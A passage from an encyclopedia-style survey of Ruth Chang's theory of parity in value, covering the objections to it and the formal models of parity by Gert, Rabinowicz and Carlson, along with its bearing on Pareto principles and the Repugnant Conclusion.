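Chang also has to distrust a similar reaction. On her view, Talentlessi is worse than Mozart and Michelangelo is on a par with him, so a series of small steps between the two sculptors must lead from being worse than Mozart to being on a par with him. It is hard to believe that any one step could make that difference either. Her best answer is that a sculptor who goes from worse to on a par still differs in value from Mozart, whereas one who became incomparable would no longer differ from him in value. Losing that difference may be a stranger effect for a small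 step to have, but someone who already accepts both incomparability and vague boundaries has little reason to think so.

Elson does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that the chain is definitely fallacious. We know the argument about baldness fails because we know that some men are bald, but we have no such independent knowledge that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. In 2022, Chang still considered indeterminacy the least plausible explanation of hard cases.

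### Whether the principle begs the question

*How It All Relates* (2017), Andersson's doctoral thesis, develops an objection first published in *Parity and Comparability* (2016). Suppose that "comparable" is not vague. Andersson thinks that any difference between two things consists of a finite number of small differences, each in a single respect. Everything is comparable with itself, so we can start with Mozart and Mozart and change one of them, step by step, into Michelangelo. If no small step can destroy comparability, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and the argument doesn't need Talentlessi. By the same reasoning, any two things are comparable unless something like the Pareto rule applies. Andersson concludes that anyone who assumes this principle about small steps is already assuming what Chang set out to prove.

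He adds that she gives no real argument for the principle. The unrestricted form seemed obvious, but the Pareto example shows that it is false, so he sees no reason to trust the same intuition about the restricted form.

Chang can reply that some steps on the route from Mozart to Michelangelo are not unidimensional. On her description, Mozart's creativity has musical respects and Michelangelo's has sculptural ones, so the route would have to remove some respects and introduce others. The route from Talentlessi to Michelangelo stays within sculpture. This difference would explain why she needs Talentlessi, but it depends on how we list the respects of creativity. If they are qualities that composers and sculptors share, like originality and technical skill, Andersson's shorter route is available. Even then, a premise is not unreasonable just because a conclusion follows quickly from it. Andersson's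 stronger complaint is that the premise lacks support.

Andersson also argues that Chang's chain might not exist even if some differences do not break down into small steps. We can imagine a sculptor clearly worse than Mozart, and we can construct another by gradually making Michelangelo worse, but the two may not be the same person. This objection seems easier to answer. If we take away nearly everything that made Michelangelo creative, we are left with a hopeless sculptor, and Andersson grants that it is counterintuitive to deny that such a person is less creative than Mozart.

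### Choosing, picking and plumping

In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues against incomparability without using the chaining argument. People decide which career to pursue, where to live and whether to have children, and they seem to do so as rational agents. If reason cannot guide a choice between incomparable options, then the options in these decisions are comparable.

Chang matches each value relation with a response. When one option is better, a rational agent chooses it. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one, perhaps by flipping a coin. Picking is arbitrary but still rational, because the agent has concluded that the options are equally good. When options are incomparable, there is no such conclusion to reach, and the agent can only plump for one. Plumping is also arbitrary, but Chang places it outside rational agency. On Sartre's account, the young man torn between joining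 the Free French and staying with his mother can only plump.

Raz thinks choices between incomparable options can be rational. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts and you want the pear. In Raz's view, wanting something is not a reason to have it, so your desire does not make the pear better. But because the fruits are incomparable, the desire can make it rational to choose the pear.

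Chang replies that your desire either is or isn't relevant to which fruit you should choose. If it is relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison, and may have made the pear better. Using it again afterwards counts it twice, and she asks why you shouldn't instead count twice the fact that the banana would help with your potassium deficiency. If the desire isn't relevant, using it to decide replaces the original choice with a different one, in which what you want does matter and the pear is better.

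This reply succeeds against the claim that the desire gives you more reason to choose the pear. But Raz may need only a weaker standard, on which a choice is rational if there is some reason for it and no overall reason against it. The pear's taste is a reason to eat it, and the banana isn't better, so eating the pear is rational. Your desire then only explains why you took the pear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the economist Amartya Sen defends a similar standard, on which a choice is justified as long as it is no worse than the alternatives.

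Chang says that this standard confuses two ways in which an option can be "not worse". In one, a positive comparison holds between the options and implies that neither is worse. In the other, neither is worse only because no such comparison holds. She thinks that rational choice is possible only in the first case. Boot finds it hard to see why this should matter to the person choosing, who knows in what respects each option is better and that neither is worse overall, whether they are on a par or incomparable. Chang's distinction is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already think that rational choice requires a positive comparison.

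### Committing and drifting

Parity gives an agent no more guidance than incomparability about which option to take, since in both cases neither option is better. Chang answers that an agent whose options are on a par can make a commitment. She distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts independent of the will, from will-based reasons, which agents create by committing themselves. Someone whose given reasons for law and philosophy are on a par might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. That gives her a new reason to be a philosopher, and she may then have most reason overall to become one. A person in the same position who commits to the financial security of law may instead have most reason to become a lawyer.

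She could also drift, going into law because it is the easiest path or because it will please her parents, without putting her will behind any feature of the career. In Chang's view, drifting is also rational because it does not go against her given reasons, but she does not create a new reason by doing it.

Unlike a promise, a commitment of this kind doesn't require anybody else to accept it. A promise gives you a reason because of a principle that already applied to you, whereas Chang holds that the will itself is the source of the reason a commitment creates. She argues that we can't explain commitments in terms of beliefs, desires or plans. She also argues that willing something to be a reason presupposes that one can succeed, just as stipulating the meaning of a word does. Given reasons still set limits, so nobody can create a sufficient reason for murder by committing to it.

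Parts of the argument from choice depend on Chang's theory of will-based reasons. Chang objects that incomparabilists can't explain how someone facing a hard choice could rationally conclude that she has most reason to take one option. But parity alone can't explain this either, because the conclusion becomes true only when a will-based reason is added. The match between relations and responses also depends on the theory, since without commitment the only response to parity would be drifting, which looks much like picking or plumping. The simpler argument, that hard choices are rational and choices between incomparables are not, works without will-based reasons but relies on the premise that Raz rejects.

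Chang also raises a double-counting objection to her own theory. The intellectual excitement of philosophy was already a given reason, and the commitment makes it count again. She replies that one fact can be two reasons if the reasons have different sources. Even so, it is not obvious why the will could create a reason when given reasons are on a par but not when they are incomparable. In *Hard Choices* she sets aside the details of when will-based reasons can arise. She could say that a rational will needs some conclusion of reason to build on, but that is close to the claim in dispute. Without an explanation, an incomparabilist could adopt her account of commitment and leave out parity.

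Chang has also argued that if we could rationally choose between incomparables, a series of rational choices could leave us worse off. Suppose A+ is better than A, and B is incomparable with both. You could trade A+ for B and then B for A, and end up with something worse than you started with. Boot points out that the same thing can happen if B is on a par with both. Chang responded that when options are on a par, which choices are permissible depends on what you chose before, but Boot thinks incomparabilists can say this too. A commitment to B would give you a reason to refuse the second trade. But on Chang's account you can undo a commitment at any moment, so it protects you only while you keep it, and someone who drifted into B has no such protection.

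## What kind of relation parity is

Chang describes parity in a positive account, separate from her argument by elimination. The account builds on the idea that comparable things have a difference in value between them and incomparable things have none. She sorts these differences by direction, which she calls bias, and by size. A difference may favour one item or neither, and its size may be zero or more than zero.

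The examples in *Hard Choices* are desserts, compared in tastiness. A bowl of lemon sorbet is tastier than a saucer of mud, so the difference between them favours the sorbet and is more than zero. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. A slice of apple pie is sweet and comforting, while the sorbet is tart and refreshing. If neither tastes better to you, the difference between them favours neither dessert. Chang holds that this difference isn't zero either, because it isn't the same as the difference between the sorbet and itself, and so the sorbet and the pie are on a par.

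| Relation | Which item the difference favours | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | A | more than zero |
| A is worse than B | B | more than zero |
| A and B are equally good | neither | zero |
| A and B are on a par | neither | more than zero |

These sizes need not come in units. Chang (2016) suggests in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that we can rank the differences. For instance, the difference in creativity between Mozart and Michelangelo could be smaller than the difference between Mozart and Talentlessi.

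### Quantity and quality

Lengths don't behave like this, because a difference in length that favours neither of two sticks is zero. By 2016 Chang was explaining the contrast by saying that values have qualities as well as quantities. The sorbet gives you a certain amount and a certain kind of pleasure, and both affect how pleasurable it is overall. If only the amount mattered, it might be reasonable to expect one dessert to give more pleasure than the other, less, or the same, but Chang sees no reason to assume this when the kind matters too.

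Things that differ in kind can still be compared. A thimbleful of sorbet is less pleasurable overall than a generous slice of pie. But a good-sized bowl of sorbet and an ordinary slice of pie are what Chang calls "in the same neighbourhood". For a given value V, she proposes that two things are on a par if they are in the same neighbourhood of V overall and very different in quality with respect to V. A legal career that offers financial security and a philosophical one that offers intellectual excitement would be an example.

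These conditions are hard to use as a test. Chang illustrates neighbourhoods with essay marks. Two essays may both deserve a B, one because it is original but poorly developed, the other because it is well written but only repeats what was said in class. They may be on a par. But if one B essay is better than another, Chang says, we have drawn the neighbourhood too roughly and need finer marks such as B+ and B−. If we have to narrow the neighbourhood until neither essay is better, we must know that neither is better before we can say that they share a neighbourhood.

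The conditions also seem too weak. In her 2016 article, Chang argues that very different things can be equally good. Coffee with whiskey gives you a kick and coffee with chocolate gives you a mellow buzz, but if enjoyment is a crude enough value, any improvement to either drink might make it the more enjoyable one. The two coffees would then be equally enjoyable, and so not on a par, even though they differ greatly in quality and are presumably in the same neighbourhood, as the conditions require. Treating the conditions as typical signs of parity, as Chang does in that article, is safer.

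Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds the idea of a difference that favours neither side obscure. In 1997 Chang had compared such a difference to distance. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, and that fact favours neither city. Carlson answers that distance belongs to pairs of things, whereas a single thing can have more value or weight than another. If we instead choose a property that each city has to some degree, such as how far north it lies, the difference favours Glasgow. He also considers the reply that "better", "worse" and "equally good" concern quantity of value, while parity concerns quality. Things would then have to share a quality before we could compare their quantities, and this sounds more like incomparability than parity.

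Chang's later account avoids that last problem, because quality now helps determine which of two things is better. But the size of the difference is still obscure. It can't simply measure how much two things differ in quality, since the two coffees differ a great deal in quality and the difference between them may be zero. The small-improvement argument is still the best reason to think that the difference between sorbet and pie is more than zero. The table describes parity coherently but adds little evidence that parity exists.

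### How parity behaves

It follows from Chang's account that parity is irreflexive, symmetric and not transitive. Nothing is on a par with itself, because everything is equal in value to itself. If one thing is on a par with another, the second is also on a par with the first. But two things that are each on a par with a third need not be on a par with each other. Suppose that apple pie is on a par with lemon sorbet in tastiness, both with and without cream, and that the pie is tastier with cream. The two versions of the pie are then not on a par, because one is tastier than the other.

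Parity is symmetric. If the difference between pie and sorbet favours neither, each is on a par with the other. Parity is also irreflexive. Nothing is on a par with itself, because the difference between a thing and itself is zero. Finally, parity is nontransitive, since pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie. Carlson shows that symmetry and irreflexivity are enough to exclude transitivity. If parity were transitive, then because sorbet is on a par with pie and pie is on a par with sorbet, it would follow that sorbet is on a par with itself. Parity can still hold among three things, as it might among apple, orange and pineapple juice.

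Parity is symmetric, irreflexive and nontransitive. It is therefore neither a kind of equality, which is reflexive and transitive, nor a kind of betterness, which is not symmetric. Incomparability has the same three properties as parity, so to distinguish the two, Chang needs the claim that the desserts differ in value.

"Not worse than" also stops being transitive. Plain pie is not worse than sorbet, and sorbet is not worse than pie with cream, but plain pie is worse than pie with cream.

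### Pareto principles

Parity affects Strong Pareto, a principle that many economists and philosophers use. It holds that if one outcome is better than another for someone and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall. Hedden (2024), in *Parity and Pareto*, observes that many well-known authors write "not worse" instead of "at least as good". The two wordings are equivalent if one of the three standard relations always holds. If things can be on a par, the "not worse" wording states a stronger principle, which Hedden calls Super-Strong Pareto. He argues that this principle is false because it makes "better than" cyclic.

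Let *a* be a career in law, *a+* the same career with $1,000 more in salary, and *b* a career in philosophy that is on a par with both.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | *a+* | *b* | *a* |
| Y | *a* | *a+* | *b* |
| Z | *b* | *a* | *a+* |

X is better than Y for Ann, who earns $1,000 more in it. It is not worse for Ben, since *b* is on a par with *a+*, or for Cal, since *a* is on a par with *b*. Super-Strong Pareto therefore implies that X is better than Y. Likewise, Y is better than Z because of Ben's extra $1,000, and Z is better than X because of Cal's. If "better than" is transitive, X is better than itself. Strong Pareto doesn't lead to this result because a career that is on a par with another is not at least as good as it, so the principle doesn't apply to these outcomes.

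On Hedden's explanation, Strong Pareto is true because one person's gain breaks the tie when two outcomes are equally good for everyone else. If the outcomes are only on a par for the others, there is no tie to break, and a small gain may not decide between them, just as the cream doesn't settle the choice of dessert. Hedden argues that several influential arguments about population, collective action and choice under uncertainty rely on the stronger principle and are unsound. He finds the same reasoning in Broome's argument from the collapsing principle, which would mean that it assumes there is no parity.

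The same problem arises when we combine respects of comparison instead of people. According to *Hard Choices*, two careers might be on a par in every respect except salary, but the better-paid one need not be better overall. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend a more cautious principle: one thing is better overall if it is better along one dimension of value and at least as good along all the others.

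### Parfit's imprecise equality

Parfit's version of the idea began with a small-improvement case about a literary prize. Neither the poet nor the novelist competing for it is better than the other, and a slightly better poet need not be better than the novelist either. Parfit called the first poet and the novelist roughly equal, and later imprecisely equal. He thought the imprecision was not due to vague words and would remain even if we knew all the facts.

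Chang reports that Parfit, in conversation, sometimes listed six relations: precisely better, worse and equal, and imprecisely better, worse and equal. This seems to keep the three familiar relations and let each be more or less exact. Chang objects that if one thing is imprecisely better than another, it is better, but two things that are imprecisely equal are not equal, because imprecise equality, unlike equality, is not transitive. She concludes that imprecise equality is a misleadingly named fourth relation, which Parfit should have called parity.

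The argument seems right, though it may not refute anything Parfit believed. Chang admits she has mostly circumstantial evidence that he accepted only three basic relations. They disagree more clearly about choice. In her view, he thought we should treat imprecisely equal options like incomparable ones, whereas she gives parity its own role.

### Ranges of value

Joshua Gert tried to account for Chang's cases with the familiar relations alone. He represents an option's value by a range of numbers, rather than the single number used in standard decision theory. He takes these numbers to be the strengths of preference that someone could rationally have for the option. One option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's.

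Suppose the value of A ranges from 3 to 4, A+ from 5 to 6, and B from 2 to 7. A+ is better than A. B's range overlaps with both of the others, so neither A nor A+ is better or worse than B. These ranges reproduce the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

But they do so in only one direction. Anything better than B must lie wholly above 7, and so is also better than A. We can therefore improve A without making it better than B, but any improvement to B makes it better than A. If A is the law career and B the philosophy career, the slightest raise for the philosopher would make the philosophy career better than the law career, while the lawyer's raise would not make the law career better than the philosophy career. Chang (2005) proves in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that this happens with any two overlapping ranges. She also notes that under Gert's rule a thing can't be as good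 as itself, since its range overlaps with itself.

Chang then proves that, given some plausible assumptions, only one other rule for comparing ranges allows for parity. Under this rule, one item is better than another if the top and bottom of its range are each at least as high as the other's and the ranges differ. Items with identical ranges are equally good, and two items are on a par only when one range extends beyond the other at both ends. This solves the problem with B, which can improve to a range of 2.5 to 7.5 and still be on a par with A.

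The new rule fails when three things are on a par. Under the rule, their ranges must fit inside one another, so anything better than both the thing with the widest range and the thing with the narrowest must also be better than the one with the middle range. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in tastiness and that pineapple has the middle range. A cocktail of apple and orange could taste better than either juice alone without tasting better than pineapple, but the rule doesn't allow this. If a different juice has the middle range, the same problem arises with a different cocktail. Chang concludes that no reasonable model of this sort can represent parity. Gert has since offered an improved version, and now regards her view and his as supporting each other.

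### Permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz kept Gert's distinction between rationally required preferences and merely permitted ones. In his analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, X is better than Y if we are rationally required to prefer X, and the two are on a par if we are permitted to prefer either one to the other.

The dessert example fits this account. Suppose reason permits two rankings, from best to worst: pie with cream, plain pie, sorbet; or sorbet, pie with cream, plain pie. Both rankings put pie with cream above plain pie, so pie with cream is better. Each pie ranks above the sorbet in one ranking and below it in the other, so both pies are on a par with the sorbet. The juice example fits too. One person may rank pineapple juice above the apple and orange cocktail, another may rank apple juice above the orange and pineapple cocktail, and a third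 may rank orange juice above the apple and pineapple cocktail, provided that all three prefer every cocktail to each of its ingredients.

Rabinowicz's model is the most successful of the formal models, but it has two awkward consequences for Chang. It allows fifteen possible relations, depending on which combinations of preference, indifference and lack of preference are permissible, whereas Chang holds that parity and the three standard relations are the only ways things can be comparable. Rabinowicz grants that the fifteen are only logical possibilities and that some may never occur, but Chang still needs a reason to stop at four. The model also explains value in terms of the attitudes we should have. Chang is sympathetic to it, but she treats how things compare and how we should respond to them as separate questions.

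Johan Gustafsson objects that Chang's argument applies equally well to preferences. If it shows there is a fourth value relation, it should also show there is a fourth preference relation, which Rabinowicz's analysis leaves out.

Gert and Rabinowicz define both parity and "better than" in terms of what we may prefer or choose, so neither of them makes parity less basic than "better than". In her reply to Gert, Chang compares this to defining colours by wavelengths of light. Such a definition covers red, blue and green alike, and nobody infers from it that red isn't really a colour.

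### A definition by "better than"

Carlson goes further and defines parity in terms of "better than" alone. X is "almost better" than Y if X is not better than Y, but either everything better than X is better than Y, or everything worse than Y is worse than X. Two things are on a par if neither is better than the other and one of two conditions holds. Either some third thing is better than one of them and almost better than the other, or one of them is better than some third thing and the other is almost better than it.

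We could improve the pie little by little until we reach a version that isn't better than the sorbet, but anything better than that version is better than the sorbet. This version is almost better than the sorbet, and it is better than the original pie, so the original pie and the sorbet are on a par. Carlson proves that parity, defined this way, is symmetric, irreflexive and nontransitive.

An incomparabilist could accept this description and say that the improved pie is incomparable with the sorbet until the last step makes it better. To exclude this, Carlson uses a strengthened form of the chaining argument, going step by step from the improved pie back to the original. He admits that there is no obvious way to defend this part of the definition without the chain. Chang therefore can't use the definition against critics of the chaining argument, and Carlson doesn't offer it as evidence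 that parity exists.

Unlike the other analyses, this one takes "better than" as basic and derives parity from it. Chang replies that a definition can pick out exactly the right pairs without saying what it is for them to be on a par. Her point is reasonable, because we can arguably define equality in a similar way. Two things are equally good if whatever is better than one is better than the other, and whatever is worse than one is worse than the other. Yet most people count equality as a distinct way for things to compare.

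### The Repugnant Conclusion

Chang has also used parity to address Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. In world A, many people lead excellent lives. A series of worlds follows, each with slightly worse lives than the one before but far more people, and each seems better than the last. If "better than" is transitive, then Z, a vast population with lives barely worth living, is better than A. Parfit's solution was that, for worlds within some range of quality of life, no number of lives below that range could make a world better. Chang (2022), in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, thinks a less demanding claim is enough. Somewhere in the series, say from P to Q, the next world is only on a par with the one before, so the chain of improvements breaks. Chang argues that P and Q can't be equally good, because we could then add people to Q until it was better than P. The same objection applies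 to her own solution unless no number of extra people would make Q better than P. But if no number would, then no number of people with even worse lives would either, since the same number of people at Q's level would be better still. Chang therefore seems to need, for at least one world, the kind of claim she hoped to avoid.
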